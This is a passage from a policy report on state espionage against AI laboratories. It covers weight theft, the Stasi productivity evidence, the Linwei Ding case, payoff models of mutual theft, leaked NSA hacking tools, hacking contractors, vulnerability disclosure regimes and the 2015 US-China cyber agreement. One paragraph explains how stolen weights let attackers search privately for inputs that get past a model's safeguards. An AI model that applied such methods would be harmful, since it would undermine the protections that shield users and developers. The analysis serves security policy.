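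A spy can often learn these things without the weights. Test results and staff messages take up far less space than a frontier model, and they record what the developer's specialists found. Someone who has only the weights must repeat the testing, and may underestimate the model without the tools and instructions that bring out its best performance. Either way, the information goes out of date when the rival finishes its next model.

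### Finding weaknesses

With a copy of the weights, an attacker can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the model's answer. The attacker can use these calculations to search in private for inputs that get past the model's safeguards or make it misread what it sees, then use those inputs against the original wherever it is running. This matters most against a country whose economy and armed forces depend heavily on the model, so the leading country's widespread use of AI can make it a more tempting target. Developers can retrain a model to resist a method of attack, but only after they learn of it.

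According to Lohn, AI companies also hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws in other people's software, which makes the companies even more attractive targets. A hacking unit may prefer these flaws to the model, since it can use them without expensive chips. Each flaw is useful only until the victim fixes it.

A saboteur may not need the weights. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the company Gladstone AI on attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. The useful secret for such attacks is how the site works, which matters to countries that lead in AI and to those that trail.

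### What East Germany got from its spies

The best measurements of what a state gains by stealing technology come from East Germany. The Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, kept a database of what its informants in the West sent home, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses it to estimate the effect of the stolen information on East German industry.

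An earlier working paper, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), describes the method in detail. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match each item to the industries it concerned. They then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and machinery, in East and West Germany. They tested whether the productivity gap with the West narrowed more in industries that had received more stolen information. The analysis allowed for each side's own research and for how far behind each East German industry had started.

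The gap did narrow more, by about 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale for each one-standard-deviation rise in the inflow of information (a typical difference between industries or years). The Stasi may have sent spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the calculation using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using cases in which an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both estimates were somewhat larger. Glitz and Meyersson also found that East German spying had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if the effect came from the stolen secrets.

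The overall benefit was modest in the 2017 version. The average productivity gap between West and East Germany was 189 percent in 1989 and would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. Electronics gained much more, with a gap of 416 percent that would otherwise have been 562 percent. The published article of 2020 gives a larger estimate, on a different measure. Without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. An East German industry that was half as productive as its Western counterpart would instead have been about 43 percent as productive. The spying also took few staff, as the Stasi's section for science and technology had only about 260 full-time employees at the end of 1988.

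Two findings about East German espionage suggest large returns to stealing weights. A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and a frontier model's weights are very high-quality information. The industries closest to the Western frontier benefited most, and China's AI companies are only months behind it. The motives are also similar. East Germany turned to espionage largely because Western countries had banned the sale of advanced technology to it, and China faces American controls on chips.

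The study also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, as measured by patents. A follower that relies on stolen models might likewise neglect the skills it would need if its spies lost their access. Historians have judged the programme more harshly. Glitz and Meyersson report that Kristie Macrakis, who worked from Stasi files, considered it a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* uses the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, to question the Stasi's economic usefulness. Individual careers can look wasteful even when the programme as a whole brings a gain, so the two kinds of evidence do not strictly contradict each other. Neither shows how a country would use a single very large stolen file, such as a model's weights.

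### Why copying a fighter is harder than copying a file

Modern weapons have been much less rewarding to steal. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) disputes the idea that a state can cheaply catch up by imitating its rivals. Before the First World War, imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. China has struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite having much more stolen material to work from. The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019) mentions claims that China took more than 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines over 15 years.

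Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. The parts of a modern fighter must all work together almost perfectly. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine aircraft. Blueprints do not enable a factory to meet such standards. China's industry still lagged in jet engines and aerospace software, so imitation saved it neither time nor money.

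This argument mostly doesn't apply to weights. A weights file is a finished product rather than a blueprint, and a copy works as well as the original on suitable hardware. The argument does apply when the thief wants to build the next model or make the chips. Lohn gives the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Building one is hard even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that exists mostly in engineers' heads. He warns that this protection is weakening because companies now write down such experience for AI agents to use, which also makes it easier to steal.

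### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft of American AI secrets involved know-how rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A state needs this knowledge to train models or to run stolen ones on a large scale.

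Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he had an intern scan his badge so he would seem to be at his office while he was in China.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and kept the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little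 evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, after the copying.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. The sentence was still above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

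The public evidence therefore shows an engineer stealing for his own business, but does not establish that a Chinese intelligence service was involved. The case also shows how hard it is to link a theft to a government, even when investigators have the files, the thief and his letters to investors. Officials and commentators often assume a larger hidden effort. Arnold considers Chinese services "very likely" to be targeting American laboratories, and according to the Gladstone report he cites, they probably already have access to weights. Both are judgements about capability and intent rather than reports of confirmed thefts.

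### American spying on Chinese companies

The best public evidence of American spying on a Chinese technology company is older and concerns telephone networks. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described an operation called Shotgiant, in which the agency broke into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, monitored executives' communications and obtained source code for some of its products.

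According to the documents, the NSA wanted to know whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army, and to find ways into Huawei's equipment so that it could spy on other countries that had bought it. Neither aim involved making products from Huawei's designs. The White House said that it did not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. In 2023 China's Ministry of State Security accused the United States of having been inside Huawei's servers since 2009. The accusation fits the leaked documents, but the ministry is an interested party.

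The agency would have similar motives to target China's AI companies today. No leak on the scale of Snowden's has shown whether it has broken into them, but a Chinese official would be naive to assume that it hasn't tried.

### The temptation in numbers

A simple model shows why states may keep stealing weights even when both would be better off if neither did. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each of two equal states can steal the other's newest AI model. The thief gains g = 5 and the victim loses l = 4. Each state also loses c = 2 from every theft, because theft increases the danger from third parties.

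If neither state steals, each gets 0. If only one steals, the thief gets 5 − 2 = 3 and the victim gets −4 − 2 = −6. If both steal, each gets 5 − 4 − 2 − 2 = −3, because the added danger from each theft lowers both states' results by 2. In the table, state A's result comes first.

| | B refrains | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −6, 3 |
| **A steals** | 3, −6 | −3, −3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by stealing. If B refrains, A gets 3 instead of 0, and if B steals, A gets −3 instead of −6. The difference is g − c = 3 in both cases. B faces the same choice, so both steal and end up with −3, when they could both have had 0 by refraining. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

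A state does better by stealing unless c is greater than g, which is 5 here. But mutual theft leaves both states worse off than mutual restraint once l + 2c exceeds g, which here happens when c is above 0.5. When c is between 0.5 and 5, both states would be better off if neither stole, yet each still gains by stealing, because it counts only the danger to itself and ignores the equal danger to its victim.

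### If the game repeats

States face the choice of whether to steal again with each generation of models, and fear of retaliation may hold them back. Suppose that both refrain until one catches the other stealing, after which both steal forever. Let p be the chance that the victim discovers a theft and identifies the thief before the next round. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of one point received in the next round, which is close to 1 for a patient government.

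A state that steals gains g − c = 3 at once. If the victim catches it, it then gets −3 in every later round instead of 0, a loss of l + 2c − g = 3 per round. Counted from the next round onwards, that loss is worth 3d/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if the gain is no greater than the expected loss:

g − c ≤ d · p · (l + 2c − g) / (1 − d)

| Discount factor d | Value today of the future losses | Chance of detection p needed for restraint |
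|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 (certain detection) |
| 0.4 | 2 | Impossible |

Patient states can therefore refrain from stealing even if they would catch only one theft in nine. If d is below 0.5, restraint fails even if the victim catches every theft. A government that expects the AI race to be decided within a generation or two of models has a low d, because it expects few more rounds in which it could face retaliation. Widespread talk of imminent superintelligence would make a promise not to steal harder to keep, even if the talk were wrong.

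Slow detection weakens deterrence further. RAND noted that skilled intruders often remain in a network for years. If the victim learns of the theft two rounds later than in the table, the thief's future losses are multiplied by d². At d = 0.9, it then takes at least a 0.14 chance of discovery to deter the theft, little changed from the table. At d = 0.6, the losses are worth only about 1.6, and even certain discovery would not deter it.

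### A leader and a follower

A better version of the model gives the United States and China different payoffs, because they are not equal. In this version, the leader gains only g = 1 from stealing but loses l = 6 when the follower steals from it, while the follower gains 5 and loses only 1. Each theft still lowers each country's payoff by 2 because of the danger from third parties.

The leader would get 1 − 2 = −1 from a theft, so it refrains. The follower would get 5 − 2 = 3, so it steals, and the leader ends up with −6 − 2 = −8. Threatening endless mutual theft would not deter the follower, because if both steal it gets 5 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 0, the same as if neither steals. Carrying out the threat would also lower the leader's payoff from −8 to −9.

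To deter theft, the follower must expect a penalty worth more than 3 from another source, such as sanctions or lost trade. If the leader catches only one theft in four, the penalty for each one it catches must exceed 12, more than twice what the model was worth to the follower. The criminal courts are far from providing this, since Ding's sentence punished one engineer and imposed no penalty on the Chinese state. The leader could instead offer the follower something worth more than 3 for not stealing, and has reason to, since it loses 8 from each theft.

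### What the model leaves out

In the model, the leader refrains from spying only because g counts one kind of gain. In practice, the leader also wants to watch the follower and find weaknesses. A spy who reads test results without copying the weights may add much less to the danger from third parties, so c would be low and the leader would spy too. Each side could then accuse the other of espionage but mean different things by the word.

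The model also assumes that every attempt succeeds and costs nothing to mount. If an attempt succeeds with probability q and costs k, a one-off theft by the follower pays only when 3q is greater than k. Weight security lowers q and raises k, so it can stop a theft that neither penalties nor retaliation would deter. Each side would go on spending to improve its chances, however, and Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models that contest, though for companies defending themselves against attackers who use AI. In his formula the chance of a breach is

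q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + D))

where q₀ is the chance before either side invests in AI, h is how much the attacker's AI strengthens the attack, and D is the protection that the defender's AI provides. Take q₀ = 0.5, with h = 1 when the attacker has not invested. If the defender builds protection of D = 3, the chance falls to 0.2. If the attacker then doubles the strength of the attack, it rises to 0.33. But the attacker's AI also learns to evade the defences. If this halves D, the chance reaches 0.44, and most of the defender's gain has gone.

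Bono finds that, for some parameter values, moderate spending on defence makes attackers spend more, because there is more protection to wear down, while heavier spending makes them give up. His model does not include intelligence services, and nobody has measured its parameters for AI laboratories. If the result does apply to them, a company that improved its security by half might attract more effort from foreign spies for a while.

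The repeated game also assumes that detection is always accurate, but a victim can blame the wrong country. Under the rule used above, one false accusation would end restraint for good. If each round had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, restraint would last about 20 rounds on average, even if both states kept their word.

Finally, the model treats each state as one person who decides whether to steal. Ding's case fits this badly, because an employee who hopes to get rich can steal on his own initiative, and his government may benefit without having asked him. The other state would see that a citizen of its rival had stolen from its laboratory, and would have to guess whether the rival government had broken a promise.

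## How does spying on rival laboratories help criminals?

Spying on a rival's laboratories can give third parties the weights or the means of stealing them. This is the cost c in the payoff model. An intelligence service may leave open a software flaw that criminals can also use, or lose its copy of a stolen model. It may also keep quiet about criminals it notices in a rival's systems, or hire hackers who sell what they take. Nobody has publicly traced a leak of frontier weights to any of these causes, so the best evidence comes from leaks of other kinds of secrets, above all the hacking tools that the NSA lost in 2016 and 2017.

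### A secret flaw stays open to everyone

AI laboratories in the United States and China run much of the same software as banks and hospitals. An intelligence service that finds a flaw in this software can tell the maker, who will fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into a rival's laboratory. If it keeps the secret, laboratories in its own country stay exposed too. A criminal gang may then find the same flaw, notice the service using it, or get hold of the tool the service uses to exploit it.

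The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a hacking tool for its own use to exploit it (Fortune, 2017). In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools online, and in April 2017 it released the Windows tool. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the files. On 12 May 2017 hackers used the tool to launch WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, locked files and demanded a ransom. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reports that it infected 200,000 to 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. The article also quotes an estimate of more than $1 billion in damage in the first four days, from the head of a security company with an interest in large figures. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

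NotPetya followed in June 2017 and used the leaked tool along with other ways of spreading. American officials called it a Russian attempt to destabilise Ukraine that got out of control and hit companies in Europe and the United States. Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The United States thus blamed other governments for the two most costly attacks, but ordinary criminals benefited too. Fortune reported in May 2017 that they had adapted other leaked NSA tools and were selling them on underground forums, apparently with less damaging results.

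Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, two months before WannaCry, so the victims were mostly people who had not installed it. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw earlier, they would have had more time, but the leak of a finished tool probably did more harm than keeping the flaw secret.

A stronger reason for doubt is that outsiders seldom find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart, two RAND researchers, studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated in 2017 that others would discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, an intelligence service that keeps one flaw to enter one laboratory runs a small risk. If discoveries are independent, the chance that someone else will find at least one flaw within the year rises to about 95 percent for a service that keeps 50 (1 − 0.943⁵⁰). That person might be a researcher who reports the flaw, which would make everyone safer.

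AI could raise the rate at which people independently find the same flaws, since two people who run similar models over the same code will tend to find the same mistakes. The evidence so far is mixed. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that the security company VulnCheck found attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws discovered by AI than other flaws in the first half of 2026. That is reassuring about flaws already on public lists, but it doesn't show how often criminals are now finding the flaws that governments keep secret.

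### A stolen copy is a second target

An intelligence service that copies a rival laboratory's model weights gives criminals more places to steal them from. The service has to move the file out of the laboratory, often through machines it has rented or hacked, and then store it on its own network. If it wants the model to be widely used, it must also share the file with army units, companies or universities, each with its own staff and forgotten backups.

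Suppose the laboratory and the intelligence service each have a 5 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, and a contractor has a 20 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the losses are independent.

| Who holds the weights | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| The laboratory | 5% |
| The laboratory and the service | 10% |
| The laboratory, the service and two contractors | 42% |
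| The laboratory, the service and four contractors | 63% |

The strongest objection is that an intelligence service may guard a model better than the company that made it. The company's copy has to be online to serve customers, while a service can keep its copy on an isolated network, as RAND's SL5 requires. In the table, a theft that stops at the service adds only 5 points. But a state that wants the full gain from copying has to run the model widely or give it to companies, which raises the risk.

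The Shadow Brokers case also weakens the objection. The NSA had strong reasons to guard its tools and more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company, but it still lost the tools, and others used them against hospitals and businesses in allied countries. A government that stole a rival's weights could lose them in the same way.

Weights differ from hacking tools in other respects. A hacking tool runs on an ordinary computer, whereas few criminals have the hardware to run a frontier model. But software makers can make a tool useless by fixing the flaw it relies on, and no single fix disables a leaked model. Warning people is also harder. An agency that loses its own tool can privately tell the software's maker, but an agency that loses a rival's weights would have to admit that it stole them, so it has a reason to stay silent.

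### Keeping quiet about other intruders

Spies who spend months inside a laboratory's network may find a criminal gang's software on a server, or see someone else gathering the weights into one place to copy them. If the spies warn the laboratory, its engineers will search the whole network and probably find them as well. Spies who want to keep their access therefore have a reason to say nothing, and the gang may then steal the weights.

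The closest public precedent is from July 2021, when the FBI secretly got into the servers of REvil, a ransomware gang, and obtained a key that could unlock the files of hundreds of businesses. The Washington Post reported that the bureau held the key back for almost three weeks, partly because it was planning an operation against the gang and didn't want to alert it. REvil went offline before the operation began. The FBI was protecting its access to criminals rather than to a foreign company, and many of the victims it kept waiting were American. An intelligence service would presumably find it easier not to warn a rival country's company.

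Intelligence services do sometimes give warnings. In 2017 The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky, a Russian security company, seen Russian government hackers using its software to look for American secrets, and told the NSA. But the victim was an ally of Israel, not the company Israel had broken into.

A simple rule describes the choice. Let p be the chance that the gang will get the weights if nobody intervenes, H the harm this would do to the service's own country, r the chance that a warning will cost the service its access, and A the value of that access. The service gains by giving a warning when

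p × H > r × A

If p is 0.3, H is 10, r is 0.5 and A is 5, the expected harm (pH) is 3 and the expected loss of access (rA) is 2.5, so the service should give the warning. If its analysts judge H to be only 6, the expected harm falls to 1.8 and it should stay silent. The weakest part of this argument is that a service can lower r by passing the warning through a security company or an ally, or by describing the gang's behaviour without explaining how it knows. A regular channel for warnings between the two governments would also help. H is also large for a service that expects a stolen model to be used against its own country's hospitals. The danger is greatest when analysts underestimate the model, or when the people who run the operation also decide whether to end it.

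### Hired hackers who sell what they take

In February 2024 someone published more than 500 documents from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked foreign targets for government clients. KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes chats in which staff complain about long hours and low pay and discuss online gambling losses with their bosses. Mei Danowski, a former intelligence analyst, thought a disgruntled employee was probably responsible for the leak. According to *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis by the security company SentinelOne, i-Soon appears to have broken into the systems of at least 14 governments and of NATO. KrebsOnSecurity found no raw stolen data in the documents, while SentinelOne lists victim data among their contents. Either way, an unhappy employee was apparently able to put a spy contractor's internal records on a public website.

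In March 2025 the US Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers and eight employees of the hacking contractor i-Soon. It alleges that i-Soon hacked both to order and on its own initiative, sold or tried to sell the results to at least 43 bureaus of China's police and state security ministries, and charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. According to the department, contractors in this market chose targets broadly, often collected information the government didn't want and sold it to others, and left many of the systems they hacked open to later intruders. When the department announced the charges, all the defendants were at large and no court had tested the allegations.

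With weights, the sequence would start with a contractor who breaks into a laboratory to find something to sell. He copies a model and offers it to a ministry. If the ministry pays too little, or pays and lets him keep a copy, he still has the file. He can then threaten the laboratory with publication, which doesn't require a buyer with a data centre. CNN reported in September 2026 that Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, already counts weights among the targets for "espionage, extortion, and resource theft".

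There are good reasons to doubt that a government would let such people near a frontier laboratory. SentinelOne describes i-Soon as competing for low-value contracts, and the company mostly sold inboxes and databases. A state that wanted Anthropic's or DeepSeek's best model would probably use its own officers. But hackers who steal on speculation don't wait for orders, and China has continued to use contractors since the charges. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a group of contractors whose internet domains the Justice Department seized in August 2026. The group had been active until that June, and the clients of the company behind it included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army.

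Well-paid contractors can also sell the sensitive tools they work with. In the best-documented example, Peter Williams, an Australian executive at a US defence contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools over three years. The company was supposed to sell them only to the US government and selected allies, but he sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government, for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He was sentenced in February 2026.

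A week later Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced a set of 23 iPhone hacking tools through three owners in one year. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using some of them. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used them against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year a profit-seeking group operating from China was using the whole set on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. According to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former employees of the American contractor L3Harris told the news site TechCrunch that the company had developed at least part of the set. Williams worked at L3Harris, but Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that how the set leaked remains unclear. Google suspects there is a market in second-hand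 tools.

### Why a defence can't admit just one spy

A government would ideally like its rival's laboratories to keep out every criminal but still admit its own intelligence service. This could be called the selective-security problem. A computer can't tell whom an intruder works for. It can distinguish spies from criminals only by their abilities or knowledge, and both differences tend to disappear.

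A laboratory at RAND's SL3 relies on gangs being less capable than states. Better AI could close that gap, and so can leaked tools. The iPhone tools went from a government-style operation to cryptocurrency thieves in less than a year. A laboratory that the NSA can enter is probably also open to Russia's services, and a Chinese service that enters an American laboratory may find North Koreans there.

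The alternative is a way in that only one intelligence service knows about. A foreign laboratory won't agree to build one, so the service has to get it covertly, which it can do by not reporting a flaw it finds or by tampering with a product the laboratory buys. Some hackers fix the flaw they used to get in so that competitors can't follow, and a careful service could do the same, but this protects only the machine it entered. Every other machine with the same flaw stays open. The service must also keep its way in secret for years, through changes of staff and contractors, which the NSA failed to do.

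Even legally required access can be exploited by the wrong people. American telephone companies must be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese state hackers had broken into several of these companies and copied information covered by such orders. The companies knew about the wiretap capability and could guard it, but a laboratory's engineers can't guard a security hole that a foreign intelligence service has hidden from them.

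### How governments weigh secret flaws at home

Every government with a hacking service faces a version of this problem at home, because a flaw that lets it into foreign networks also exposes its own companies. Its decision to report a flaw or keep it secret affects foreign laboratories too. When the NSA reports a flaw to Microsoft, Chinese companies that use Microsoft's products can install the fix.

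The United States makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker about each newly discovered flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published the rules in November 2017, after criticism that attackers had exploited flaws the government had withheld. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes that the NSA runs the secretariat, so an agency that uses secret flaws also administers the process for disclosing them. Officials say they disclose most of the flaws they find. One official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by doing so. Outsiders can't check either statement, because the decisions are secret.

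Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called WannaCry "yet another example" of the harm done when governments stockpile software flaws, according to Fortune. By contrast, *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) discusses an Atlantic Council study which argues that the United States must strengthen its supply of hacking tools to stay competitive. The security company Rapid7 wants the federal process for handling flaws updated now that AI is finding them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a separate federal effort to coordinate the disclosure and repair of flaws found by AI.

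Since September 2021, China has required any company doing business there to report a security flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. When Alibaba failed to report a serious flaw in the widely used program Log4j to the ministry in 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with its cloud business.

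Early reporting can help a government organise repairs, but critics object to who else sees the reports. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the ministry passes them to a national response centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor that has worked for the army. State security also runs its own database, to which 151 companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso think that state security almost certainly evaluates these for hacking. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission goes further in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), stating that state security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

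The effect on attacks is harder to establish. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) treated this as confirming earlier fears. Cary and Del Rosso are more cautious because Microsoft had less than a year of data.

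The Chinese system also collects unrepaired software flaws in one place and gives many organisations access to them, apparently including contractors. Value the Markets' *Behind the doors of a Chinese hacking company* reports that chat records in the i-Soon leak indicate that China's police ministry gave hacking companies working demonstrations of unrepaired flaws. A disgruntled employee who could publish i-Soon's contracts could presumably publish such a demonstration too, which would equally expose American and Chinese laboratories running the affected software.

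Both systems deal with software flaws. Neither requires an intelligence service that has stolen a foreign model to consider what would happen if it lost the copy, or a service that sees criminals in a foreign laboratory to consider warning the laboratory.

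## What did the 2015 US–China agreement ban, and did it work?

In September 2015, President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping promised that neither the US nor the Chinese government would hack companies to help its own country's businesses. Chinese intrusions into Western companies had dropped steeply by the following spring, but most of the drop came before the promise. By 2018, the United States was accusing China of breaking the agreement.

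### The spying Washington objected to

The agreement banned commercial espionage, which is a state's theft of secrets to give its companies an advantage. According to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, the United States considered such theft irresponsible but hacking for national security acceptable. It also saw collecting general economic intelligence as normal, and thought a government did wrong only when it spied for particular companies. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), few other countries would have recognised this distinction.

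The distinction suits the United States better than China. American companies are mostly private, and the government said it gave them no stolen secrets, so a ban would change little for it. The Chinese state controls the country's most important industries, and an article in The Cipher Brief argues that Chinese leaders found it alien to treat private companies as off limits. The United States didn't propose the rule to the United Nations expert group on cyber security for its 2015 report. It probably knew that countries like China and Russia would block it, according to The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* (2017). Its remaining option was to put pressure on Beijing directly.

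### From the indictments to the summit

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant publicly traced years of thefts from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based in Shanghai. China's foreign ministry called such accusations irresponsible. Edward Snowden's leaks about American hacking followed within months and made it harder for Washington to rebuke Beijing, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, which had since bought Mandiant.

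In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of the unit on 31 counts. These were the first criminal charges against known state hackers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. The victims were the steelworkers' union and five companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. Prosecutors alleged that one officer stole pipe designs for Westinghouse's nuclear plants while the company was building four of them in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another allegedly took cost and cash-flow data and lawyers' messages from the solar company SolarWorld during a trade dispute. The unit also had an officer build a "secret" database about the steel industry for a state-owned company, according to the indictment. If the allegations are true, the army was doing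 commercial work for particular customers.

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the assets of foreign hackers who stole trade secrets. That month the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of federal employees, detected a breach of 22 million records that was later blamed on China (The Hill). The sanctions that officials prepared that summer were apparently meant to punish the theft of trade secrets, not the breach, according to *U.S. Considers Sanctions Against China For Cyber Hacking And Trade Secret Misappropriation*, an article by the law firm Orrick. Government personnel files are an ordinary target for foreign spies, so by its own rule the United States had little ground to complain about the breach.

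By the end of August, weeks before Xi's first state visit, the White House was debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals (Hackett, 2015, *White House mulls sanctioning China over cyber espionage*). In early September Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party official in charge of political and legal affairs, made a hurried, unscheduled trip to Washington. By the middle of the month the administration had reportedly decided not to impose the sanctions before the visit (Fortune, 2015). Obama kept up the pressure in public, calling the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*).

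### What the two presidents promised

In the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the United States and China agree that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", such as trade secrets and private business data, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to particular companies or industries. This is a political commitment without the legal force of a treaty. Spetalnick and Martina (2015) report in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* that Obama called it a "common understanding" while threatening sanctions against Chinese hackers who persisted.

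Almost every phrase in the promise narrows it.

| Words | What they leave out |
|---|---|
| "conduct or knowingly support" | Thefts by companies or freelance hackers that the government can say it knew nothing about |
| "cyber-enabled" | Secrets that a bribed employee or other human agent hands over |
| "theft" | Intruders who only watch, or who prepare for later sabotage |
| "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" | Theft for military or other security purposes, even if a company profits from it |

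The last limit caused the most trouble. Burke observes that both leaders tacitly accepted hacking for national security without explaining where it ended and commercial hacking began. The Diplomat gives examples that fit both descriptions. A state may steal a weapon design for its army, and the manufacturer also profits. It may steal medical or energy technology to help an industry, and also gain healthier soldiers or a more secure fuel supply. In 2014 American prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over stolen technology for military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35 fighters. FireEye called this economic espionage, although fighter designs are an obvious military target.

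An accuser also has to show what the thief's government intended. The espionage counts against Linwei Ding failed on a similar point, and an outsider who finds an intruder in a company's network has much less evidence than Ding's prosecutors had. The promise was also written with blueprints and business plans in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers model weights.

The other commitments dealt with ordinary cybercrime. Each side would answer the other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and a hotline would handle disputes over requests. The fact sheet set no penalty for breaking the ban on commercial theft, gave neither side a right to inspect anything, and named nobody to judge an accusation. China didn't admit to any past theft either, so it gave up little by signing.

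### Talks and imitators

The talks went further than many sceptics expected. US and Chinese officials met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. They agreed on guidelines for requests, held an exercise to rehearse their response to an attack, and set up a regular status report on cybercrime cases, according to Chua (2017), in *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. A separate group of senior experts discussed international rules in May 2016. The two sides also worked together to make arrests and take down some networks of hijacked computers and fake websites. China sent senior leaders to the June meeting even though the American secretary of homeland security had pulled out because of a mass shooting in Orlando, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016).

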